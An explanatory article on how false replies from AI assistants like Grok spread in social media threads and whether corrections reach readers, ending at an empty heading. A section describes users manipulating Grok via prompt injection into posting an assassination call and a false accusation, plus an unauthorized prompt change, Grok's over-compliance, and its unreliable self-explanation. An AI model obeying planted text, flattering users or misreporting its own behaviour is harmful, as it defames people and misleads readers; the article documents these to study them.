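# Do public corrections undo falsehoods spread by AI assistants in social media threads?

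## Assistants that answer in public, and the ways their errors are corrected

An embedded assistant is an AI chatbot that a social platform builds into its service and that replies in public threads when users tag it. The best known is Grok, the assistant on X (formerly Twitter), developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users ask it who is in a photograph, what a post means or, very often, whether a claim is true. A false reply is a public post in which an embedded assistant states something untrue, whether by error or because someone manipulated it.

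An error in a private chat misleads only the person who asked, unless that person repeats it, but an error in a thread is visible to everyone who reads that far. It appears under the post that prompted the question and comes from an account that carries the platform's own brand. If someone notices the error, a correction may follow, meaning any later message that says the claim was false. It is unclear how much this helps, because many readers of the false reply will never return to the thread, and some who see the correction will doubt it or will already have acted on what they read. The effect of corrections therefore depends partly on reach (here, the share of misled people who see the correction) and partly on how a correction affects someone who has already absorbed the false claim.

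### How a public reply comes about

Grok began answering tags in posts and replies on 7 March 2025. That day, the German news site heise online published *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, which relayed Grok's own explanation that a user could continue the conversation without tagging it again. The site tried this and got no answer.

To get a public answer, a user tags @grok in a post, usually beneath somebody else's post. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 pairs of prompts and answers from the first three months and found that 79.8% of the prompts were in existing threads. The model reads the question and the post it concerns. According to X's help page, Grok determines whether to also search public X posts and the web. The answer typically appears beneath the question within seconds, according to Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, which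 leaves no time for an editor to read it first. People can then like it, repost it or argue with it, as they can with any other post. To ask privately, a user can instead press a button on the post, which opens a chat on their own screen.

The answers often give readers little to check. Of those that Wack and Warren collected from January and February 2026, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. X's help page warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information" and tells users to verify what they get, but few people who see a reply in a thread will have read that page.

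Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok answered about 62% of the posts that called on it between mid-August and mid-November 2025. Wack and Warren note that X now restricts answers to paying subscribers when demand is high. But the volume of requests is very large. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling @grok in the last week of August 2025.

Estimates vary of how many of these are requests to check a fact. Mei and colleagues classified 21.7% of interactions as fact-checking, and Bobek and colleagues classified 17.8% of prompts as verification. In an early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found only 7.6%, counting English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot together. At the August volume and the 62% answer rate, these shares imply very roughly 330,000 to 960,000 verdicts a week. If one in a hundred were wrong,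 thousands of false replies would appear in threads every week.

The rival bot, AskPerplexity, belongs to Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine. It also answers users who tag it on X, although X does not own it. Its errors appear under Perplexity's name, and Perplexity would be responsible for withdrawing them.

Meta has begun testing a similar assistant on Threads, its competitor to X. A May update to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the test, which lets users mention @meta.ai in posts and replies. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* named the first countries as Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and reported that users could mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts, though they cannot block it. The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) reported on 27 July that public replies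 were still limited to those five countries, while Meta was opening private chats with the assistant to all Threads users. Meta said that some people wanted the AI's context without sharing the conversation publicly. Assistants on other platforms, including Instagram, also usually answer in private chats, so most of what researchers know about embedded assistants comes from X.

### Five forms of correction

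Once somebody notices a false reply, any of five things may happen to it, and several may happen at once.

| Form | Who issues it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | The assistant, usually after a user challenges it | A new reply in the same thread |
| Deletion | The platform or the company behind the assistant; sometimes, it seems, the user who asked | Nowhere: the false reply disappears |
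| Company statement | The company behind the assistant | The company's own accounts or website, and press reports |
| Community Note | Contributors who have signed up to write and rate notes | Directly under the post it concerns |
| Reply or article | Any user, journalist or professional fact-checker | In the thread, or on another site |

A retraction is a correction in which the source of a false claim, or the company behind it, withdraws the claim. Self-corrections are retractions, and so are company statements that admit the error. Notes, articles and other people's replies come from outside, so a reader who trusted the assistant has to choose whether to believe it or a stranger.

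The advantage of a self-correction is that it appears in the same thread and under the same name as the error. But someone generally has to ask for it, and more than a third of requests to Grok went unanswered in the period Mei and colleagues studied. The original reply also stays up, and a reader who sees only that reply, or a screenshot of it, has no sign that a correction exists.

Deleting a false reply is only loosely a correction, because it keeps later readers from seeing the error but doesn't alert people who have already read it. Deletion may also have little to do with accuracy. When Mei and colleagues rechecked their sample of Grok's replies after 48 hours, they could retrieve only 85% of them. In most of the deleted cases they spot-checked, the user's question was gone too, so perhaps users had removed their own posts and the answers disappeared as a result.

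Company statements tend to address a type of error rather than correct individual threads. In July 2025 xAI explained two faults in a new version of Grok, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When users asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions and published the changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The statement is useful to people who follow the company, but someone who had read a faulty reply in a thread would have needed to come across it separately.

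Outsiders' corrections can be far more specific. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, has published an article on fact-checks that Grok got badly wrong. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines similar errors made as that conflict unfolded, and mentions earlier ones about the fighting between India and Pakistan and the protests in Los Angeles. An article can include more evidence than a short reply, but it appears on a different site from the error. A reply from another user appears in the same thread, where it competes with all the other replies for attention.

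### How a Community Note gets onto a post

A Community Note is a note that X users write about a post. It becomes visible to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Anyone who meets the enrolment threshold can contribute. A note has at most 280 characters and, according to X's developer documentation, must include a link to a source. The writer must also classify the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that AI note writers joined in September 2025 and accounted for about 18% of notes with "helpful" status by early January.

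Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply count these votes. *Community Notes by X*, an explainer of the ranking algorithm, describes how the system converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and fits a model that treats each one as a sum of four terms:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is the individual rater's generosity. The product fᵤ × fₙ represents shared viewpoint. The algorithm uses past ratings to infer where each rater and each note lie on a spectrum, and the product is large when they lie on the same side. The last term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. The note appears if iₙ is high enough, and in the basic model that X published, the threshold was about 0.4.

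In an invented example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and they fall into two camps with fᵤ at +1 and −1. If the +1 camp gives a note 1 and the other gives it 0, the values iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.5 reproduce these ratings exactly, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, and the note stays hidden. It would stay hidden even if the approving camp were nine times the size of the other, because the same values would still fit every rating. If both camps give the note 1, the fit is iₙ = 0.8 and fₙ = 0, and the note appears. The real scorer also pulls large values towards zero, so actual scores run lower, but the logic is the same. This is what X means in its guide by saying that the program does not work by majority rule.

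A note that passes the threshold is displayed directly under the post. X says its staff cannot edit notes, though the author of the post can request an additional review. A note can also lose its displayed status. The Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that rebutted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned "helpful" status in about three hours. A Telegram channel then urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note down, and within about a day the note had lost that status.

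The system is rather poorly suited to correcting false replies. Contributors seldom write notes on replies, and an assistant's answer is always a reply. Wack and Warren found one displayed note among 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to verify. Other people wrote those replies, but there is little reason to expect better coverage of Grok's own. In addition, X shows only notes that call a post potentially misleading. If Grok wrongly tells readers that an accurate post is false, contributors cannot put a confirming note under that post and have to flag Grok's reply instead.

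Meta runs a similar program, which also requires agreement between contributors who have typically disagreed. Meta first built its system on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to its Oversight Board.

### What a correction might undo

Bobek and colleagues give "Who is in this picture?" as an example prompt from their data. Suppose a user asks this under a photograph of a street fight, and the assistant names a man who was nowhere near it. A correction posted in the thread an hour later might repair three different things.

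The first is a false belief, that this man was in the fight. A correction addresses this directly, and the reviews that Wack and Warren cite found that corrections reduce belief in false claims on average. But a false claim may continue to shape people's reasoning after they have read and understood its correction, which is called the continued influence effect. A reader could accept that the assistant named the wrong man and still find it easier to believe that he started some other quarrel.

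A reader who gives up the belief entirely may still think a little worse of the man, without being able to say why. "It was not him" removes a reason to dislike him without giving the reader a reason to like him. Belief in the claim and opinion of the man can therefore recover by different amounts, and an experiment that measures only whether people think the claim is true could overstate how complete a correction is.

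Finally, a reader may have already acted on the false reply by reposting it, sending the man an insult or writing to his employer. With other false replies, the action might be a vote or a medical decision, since DFRLab lists false election information among Grok's past errors and medical advice among the things people ask it to verify. A correction that arrives in time can prevent further acts like these, but it can't by itself undo earlier ones. A reader can delete a repost, and an employer can reinstate someone it has dismissed, but only if they see the correction and care enough to act on it.

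## How false claims get into an assistant's public replies

Nobody has directly measured how often AI assistants' public replies are wrong. In the closest attempt, Renault, Mosleh and their co-authors hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts from X and compared the ratings with AI verdicts on the same posts. Wack and Warren give the figures from the newest version of the paper, *Fact-checking using AI* (September 2026). Grok-3's verdicts on 188 posts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

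Earlier versions gave different figures. The February 2026 version, still called *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and put Grok at 54.5%, Perplexity's bot at 57.7% and the fact-checkers at 64.0%, so both bots scored significantly lower than the fact-checkers. If both sets of figures are for the same bot, Grok has since caught up with the fact-checkers mainly because they agreed less with one another on the larger set of posts.

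The February version also found that Grok models did better when researchers queried them through the API, the interface for software developers, than when users tagged the bot on X. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots through an API, OpenAI similarly objected that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. For Grok, at least, API tests may make the replies that people see in threads look better than they are.

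### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Fact-checkers can rate the same post differently because many posts mix true and false claims. A post may quote a real statistic and draw a bad conclusion from it, and one fact-checker will rate the statistic while another rates the conclusion. The 57.9% therefore doesn't show that Grok is wrong 42% of the time, since the same reasoning would make each fact-checker wrong about 41% of the time.

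Suppose the only ratings are true and false. When all three fact-checkers give the same rating, every pair agrees, and when they split two to one, only one pair in three does. If overall agreement is 59.3%, they were unanimous on about 39% of posts and split on the other 61%. Even an assistant that always sided with the majority would match a randomly chosen fact-checker on all of the unanimous posts but only two-thirds of the split ones, or about 80% of posts overall. With more than two ratings the numbers would change, but an agreement score still wouldn't distinguish a difference of emphasis from a flat error.

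Cases where one bot rates a claim true and the other rates it false are more informative, because one of them must be wrong unless the claim is too vague to have an answer. *@Grok Is This True?* found that Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other like this on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. If the two were wrong equally often, each was wrong on at least 7% of these posts, and on more if they sometimes made the same mistake. Wack and Warren ran a similar check on Grok's replies from January and February 2026. Among the posts that Perplexity's model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They therefore disagreed on roughly 18% of verdicts, which implies an error rate of at least 9% each if they were wrong equally often.

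Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports from the first version of the Renault study that the bots called true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these disagreements are only apparent. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37.4% of the notes dealt with framing, context, outdated information or side details rather than disputing the central claim.

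All of these figures are consistent with an error rate of about one in ten clear verdicts, though this is a rough guess based on comparisons between imperfect judges. *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025, or roughly 50,000 a week. Even if many of these requests got no clear verdict, an error rate of one in ten would mean thousands of false replies a week in English alone.

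### Breaking news

The assistant sometimes does much worse than an average like this suggests. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, writes that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but he strongly advises against trusting it on a fast-moving story. His examples include false answers about American strikes against Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach.

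Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that language models have no existing information about what is happening now. An assistant can search for it, but in the first hours after an event, a search may turn up little more than rumours and other people's posts.

An assistant can make false claims even when it relies on accurate reports. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, and used another AI model to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok replied several times that the footage appeared real, relying on coverage by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. That coverage was accurate, but it was about the war in general,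 and it made the fabricated scene look plausible.

An assistant that lacks evidence does not always give a false reply. During the same days, a rumour spread that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers about the rumour that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

The assistant also does better once someone has published a fact-check it can find. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looked at the war that began with US and Israeli attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19 runs Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that published 92 checks and investigations before the ceasefire on 8 April. Grok's mentions of Factnameh rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on the next. Many concerned footage from a school in Minab that had been hit by a missile. Several posts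 wrongly attributed the footage to earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19 counted citations but did not score the answers, and it acknowledges that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material. Full Fact saw a similar pattern in two cases, where Grok correctly debunked claims by referring to fact-checks the charity had since published.

A professional check takes time to write, though, and people ask their questions straight away. For many claims nobody will ever write one.

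### Misread images and video

In Wack and Warren's data, only 5% of the answered requests were about whether a picture or video was genuine, while 89.8% were about whether a claim was true. But the picture and video requests account for many of the best-documented errors, perhaps because a wrong answer is easy to prove when the picture is a known fake.

DFRLab's main example was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which posts presented as Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. The video drew more than 6.8 million views, and users tagged Grok under it 353 times and received 312 answers. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the answers said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Some answers described text in the video that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was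 "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in replies that called the video inauthentic, but some answers still treated the footage as real. Figures from one viral video can't establish a general error rate, but they show that Grok can repeat a false claim many times before a reliable outside source is available.

An AI assistant can notice a relevant clue and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025), the German broadcaster DW tested Grok with an AI-generated image of a burning aircraft hangar. Grok linked the image to real incidents at airfields in England, the United States and Vietnam, and took part of a TikTok watermark as evidence that it was authentic. In another case, Grok told users in Portuguese that a video of an anaconda several hundred metres long was real, even though it had recognised a ChatGPT watermark.

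Identifying people from images carries a more personal risk. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely viewed thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman from a screenshot of a video. Grok tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Such a reply exposes the account's owner to strangers' anger whether or not the match is right.

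### Different answers to the same question

The airport video also shows how much the answers can vary. Within a single minute, Grok denied the airport's destruction and confirmed that strikes had damaged it. At different times it placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Its answers about accounts that looked official varied just as much. In one post it called a commentary account the official account of Iran's military, and in another it denied this.

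Language models write an answer piece by piece and usually choose among the likely continuations with some randomness. The search results and surrounding posts can also differ between requests, so a correct answer in a thread does not guarantee that the next one will be correct. When the man who uploaded the airport video tagged Grok, it contradicted him, but it sometimes confirmed his claim when later users asked again.

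With enough requests, a false reply becomes very likely. If each answer about the airport had an independent 31% chance of confirming that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv, three questions would produce at least one confirmation about two-thirds of the time. Anyone who preferred that answer could then share it and leave out the others.

### Fabricated pages and missing sources

Sometimes the search works as designed and finds a page that somebody wrote to deceive. The risk is highest in a data void, a subject with so little reliable material that a search may return only the deceptive page. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) created such voids by inventing 56 conspiracies and generating a web page for each. The researchers discarded ideas that overlapped with harmful narratives already in circulation. As a baseline, they recorded how ChatGPT answered questions on the same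 subjects before they introduced the pages.

The study also describes how the people who spread a fabricated claim may urge others to look into it themselves. A sceptical reader who tags an embedded assistant under the post is doing what they urged. If the only page on the subject comes from the same people, checking the claim may make it look better supported.

Evidence from ordinary chatbots suggests that the quality of the available web pages affects their answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* cites a working paper by Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test in July 2026, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and it attributed the claim to a report in the magazine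 Le Point. Le Point had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had promoted a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did add that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, and few replies in a thread are that long.

Readers could catch some of these mistakes if the assistant showed where its information came from, but only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's data gave a link or named a source. Another AI model, Claude, labeled the answers, so the exact share may be off by a little. In the remaining answers, about seven in ten, a reader could not tell whether a claim came from Reuters or from a page somebody had made up the day before.

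A reply can cite a source and still be wrong, as the replies about the collapsing buildings showed. NPR mentions a Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI summaries, in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims.

### Changes to the assistant's instructions

A company gives its assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question. A change to these instructions can affect every thread at once, including threads about unrelated subjects.

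xAI had trouble of this kind even before Grok began answering tags in public. In February 2025 users discovered that an update to the system prompt had stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, the company's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change through without approval. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that some people had suspected Musk or his lieutenants of meddling with the answers for political reasons since soon after Grok's launch.

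In May 2025, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions. In one example from DW, a user asked about the television company HBO and received information about South Africa. Trump had said that white South Africans faced genocide, but DW notes that there is no proof of this. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that it had conducted a thorough investigation.

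Outsiders can do little to test such explanations. xAI has published its system prompts, which helps, but it discloses little about its training data or its other ways of controlling the model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. A published prompt also cannot show who changed an earlier one, or why.

Unlike a misread photograph, errors of this type repeat the same theme across unrelated threads, so people notice them quickly. A subtler change that biased answers on a single disputed subject could go unnoticed for much longer.

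### Prompt injection

People outside the company can also interfere with an assistant through prompt injection, which means planting text where an AI will read it so that the AI follows it as an instruction. An embedded assistant is exposed to this because it reads what strangers have written, including the question, the post above it and anything it looks up. Models do not reliably distinguish material they should report on from instructions they should follow.

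In August 2026, X users manipulated Grok into repeating text from their profiles. Grok's account then posted a call for Elon Musk's assassination and a false accusation that he had committed a serious crime. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes the episode, and an earlier IBTimes UK report dated the posts to 11 August and described them as widely shared. Readers of these replies, or of screenshots of them, would have seen the accusation under Grok's name, with nothing to show that a user had written it.

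According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarised Futurism's report, the label "prompt injection" came from Grok, which used it when users asked for an explanation and called the accusation a system error without evidence or basis. The accusation was indeed baseless, but Grok's account of the cause deserves some caution, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated like any other answer and can be wrong. Based on the press accounts, Grok may have been repeating text because users asked it to, without treating the profiles as a source of commands.

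Users can also steer an assistant by pressing it until it complies. After Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to PolitiFact. In *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of more than a million posts from 180,000 conversations involving Grok, users often called on the assistant as an authority in polarised arguments about elections, conflicts and social controversies, and these hostile exchanges exposed brittle safeguards. This suggests why users try to trick Grok in threads, where success gives them a public statement from the platform's own assistant beneath an opponent's post, rather than just a screenshot of a private chat.

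### Tests outside threads

Most regular testing of chatbots takes place in their own apps, where testers ask the questions directly. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, on ten false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. Six chatbots, again including Grok, debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but the chatbots still failed less often than the first page of search engine results.

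The two tests used different claims and different sets of chatbots, so the slightly better result in July does not show that the models had improved. Every narrative in these audits was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and neither figure is an error rate for replies in threads. On X, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true. If about half of all questioned posts are false, and an assistant fails on a quarter of those, it would be wrong on roughly one post in eight even if it never rejected a true one. This is close to the estimate from clashing verdicts, although the audit figures are averages over several chatbots and Grok may have done better or worse than the rest.

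It is also hard to know how well these results describe the current assistant. The newest comparison with fact-checkers covers Grok-3, and its data on requests end in September 2025. The replies DFRLab studied date from June 2025 and those Wack and Warren studied from early 2026, but neither study identifies the model version. NewsGuard and NPR also refer only to Grok. The company, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, according to an InternetUA article based on TechCrunch's reporting (Syzov, 2026). NPR ran its test that month and may have included the new model. None of these studies compares Grok 4.5's replies in threads with fact-checkers' ratings.

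## Who sees a false reply, and whether they believe it

Few people see a typical reply from Grok. In Bobek and colleagues' sample of replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, the median reply had 44 impressions. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so the 44 may include repeat views by the same person and views by people who scrolled past without reading. The median reply received no likes, reposts or replies.

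The position of Grok's replies probably explains much of this. About four in five prompts are replies in an existing thread, and Grok's answer appears one step further down, where only people who open the thread and keep reading will find it. The posts that users ask about have far larger audiences, averaging about 1.2 million impressions according to the same paper. A few enormous posts pull that average up, so it isn't directly comparable with a median. Still, it seems safe to say that most people who see a questioned post never see Grok's answer.

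Bobek and colleagues suggest that the main reader of an answer is the person who asked for it. If that were always true, a false reply in a thread would do little more damage than an error in a private chat. But even with a median of 44, the total audience could be very large.

### How a small median can hide a large total

The median view count would stay the same however many people saw the most popular replies. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 replies, suppose 990 get 44 views each, nine get 5,000 each, and one gets 500,000. The median is 44, but the total is about 589,000 views, and the most popular reply accounts for 85% of them.

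Suppose that one in ten of the 990 ordinary replies is false. Those 99 false replies get 4,356 views in total. If the most popular reply is also false, it adds 500,000 views, more than a hundred times as many. The number of people who see something false therefore depends heavily on whether a handful of viral replies are correct, which can't be determined from an average error rate.

A few replies also get far more views than most, but Bobek and colleagues do not report total views or describe the most-viewed replies. The evidence on those replies comes mainly from news stories about individual cases. In one thread, for example, Grok accused a woman of celebrating children's deaths. NPR described the thread as widely viewed but did not give a count.

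Small audiences add up even when no reply goes viral. If half of all replies get at least 44 views, the average is at least 22. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million fact-check requests. If Grok and Perplexity's bot answered 62% of them, they posted about a million answers, which got at least 23 million views in total. If one in ten answers were false, the false ones would account for more than two million of those views. This estimate is rough because the median of 44 views comes from Grok's replies of all kinds in its first three months, and fact-checks may have larger or smaller audiences than other replies.

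Many users may also ask about the same post. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 36,675 requests concerned 29,294 posts. They had collected only a tenth of the matching requests, so the true number of requests per post was higher. Several false replies under one post can each show the same claim to a small audience, and a reader who sees two or three of them may take the repetition as confirmation.

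Requests to Grok tend to cluster on posts that are already spreading. Mantzarlis introduced a public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language requests to Grok, and he considers a large number of requests a good sign that a post could contain viral misinformation. But the answers may reach only a small part of a viral post's audience. If each of the 312 answers that DFRLab counted under the fake airport video had received the median 44 views, together they would have had under 14,000, about 0.2% of the video's 6.8 million. Answers under such a popular post probably got more views than the median, but they would have needed hundreds of times as many to reach most of the people who saw the video.

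### Screenshots and repeated claims

X's view counts do not include people who see a reply as a screenshot or hear its content from someone else. Screenshots and retellings can reach many more people than the original, because users post them from their own accounts, where their followers see them.

Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* gives an example from 2025. When users asked Grok about a set of genuine photographs, it claimed in one answer that they dated from the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. In another, it said that a reverse image search could not find the exact source. One user posted a screenshot of the second answer as proof, with the words "You're sharing fake photos", although the answer had not called them fake.

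People can also pick the answer they like. In a case described by The Quint, an Indian news site, a woman posted a statistical claim, and another user asked Grok to check it. Grok's reply seemed to support her, so she posted a screenshot of it in her defence. Perplexity's bot at first agreed with her too, but answered differently when somebody changed the question. A more detailed prompt from another user produced a response that her comparison of two Indian states might be misleading, but anyone who saw only the screenshot would have missed the other responses.

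Two cases from the war in Gaza show how far a false reply can spread once users repeat it in their own words. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, Grok told users in July 2025 that a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. An Associated Press photographer had taken it at a community kitchen in Gaza that month. Users repeated Grok's claim and called for X to flag the authentic picture as misinformation. In August, Grok wrongly said that a photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City showed a Yemeni child in 2018. The answer spread widely, and a French lawmaker who had shared the photograph was publicly accused of spreading disinformation.

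Politicians sometimes repeat an AI assistant's errors. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* reports that Grok gave wrong answers about television footage of the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration, and that many high-profile posts by American politicians relied on those answers. People who read such a post may not know that the claim came from an AI assistant. A correction under Grok's reply would do little for readers who never saw the reply and have no reason to look for it.

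Journalists noticed all of these cases because they spread, so they can't show how often screenshots outperform the originals. They do show that a reply with very few views can matter a great deal if one of its readers has a large following.

### Assistants that are always wrong

A false reply misleads only readers who believe it at least partly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how readily people follow an assistant with a bad record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

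The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The table shows the share of participants who agreed with the assistant at the end of the fifth conversation. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the assistant gave about half of the participants a false answer. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a false answer.

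| Experiment | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

People relied less on the assistant that had misled them when they got feedback, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still talked 48% of participants out of a correct answer they had been nearly certain about. The assistant with a perfect record persuaded 38%, but the two groups had only 97 people in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that only about 3% of participants would have switched at random.

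Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and falls only when people learn of errors. Readers of public replies seldom get such feedback, so their trust may stay high. Someone who asks Grok about a photograph and moves on, for example, may never learn that the answer was wrong. Many people also have little experience with Grok, since 76.8% of users in Bobek and colleagues' sample prompted it only once, although some will have asked other questions that the sample missed.

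People may accept an assistant's answer even when they know it is unreliable. Participants in Experiment 1 who received feedback on the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% still adopted its final answer. They were unsure of their own answers, and perhaps a fluent argument from a poor adviser seemed better than a guess.

### From a private chat to a public reply

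A chat in this experiment resembles a question in a thread in some ways. The conversations were short, averaging 1.2 minutes and about six messages in Experiment 1, well under the five-minute limit. Participants were also unsure about many of the factual questions they answered, and people who tag an assistant to check a claim are often unsure about it too.

But the assistant in the experiment was trying to persuade people. The researchers allowed it to invent false information, and it could respond to each participant's objections. Grok usually answers once, and most of its readers have not asked it anything. Other users may dispute the answer in the same thread, but their feedback is less trustworthy than a researcher's. The participants also had no money or reputation at stake, most of them were students, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. Questions about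 billiard balls probably arouse less loyalty than questions about elections. So the percentages in the table are poor estimates of how many people a reply on X would convince.

In a closer comparison, some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Without feedback, this message persuaded 19% of participants when the assistant had been right before, which was half the rate for conversation. When the assistant had been wrong before, it persuaded 16%, a third of the rate for conversation. Most of Grok's replies contain more than a bare verdict, so their effect on readers who are confident of the opposite may fall between that of a one-line message and that of a conversation.

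The one-line messages persuaded fewer people, but they also gave people less chance to spot a falsehood. In the first four rounds without feedback, assistants that disagreed with a participant in conversation succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 48% when arguing for a false one. With one-line messages, the rates were 25% for true answers and 32% for false ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that a conversation can expose the weaknesses of a false position. Someone who reads one short reply and scrolls on doesn't have that chance to notice them.

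Other experiments differ on how much the conversation itself matters. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes a study of 180 people who read a news article and then either discussed it with an AI model or read the model's summary. Those who talked to a misleading chatbot later had the most false memories of the article. A misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest versions did, and with 36 people in each group the difference could have been chance. However, in an experiment with thousands of American voters, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written articles reduced belief in false election rumours about as much as chatbot conversations did, so text alone can change beliefs on at least some subjects.

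AI models also seem able to persuade people of false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. With its safeguards disabled, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it. These were again conversations with a model that the researchers had told to persuade.

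### Wrong and unsure verdicts

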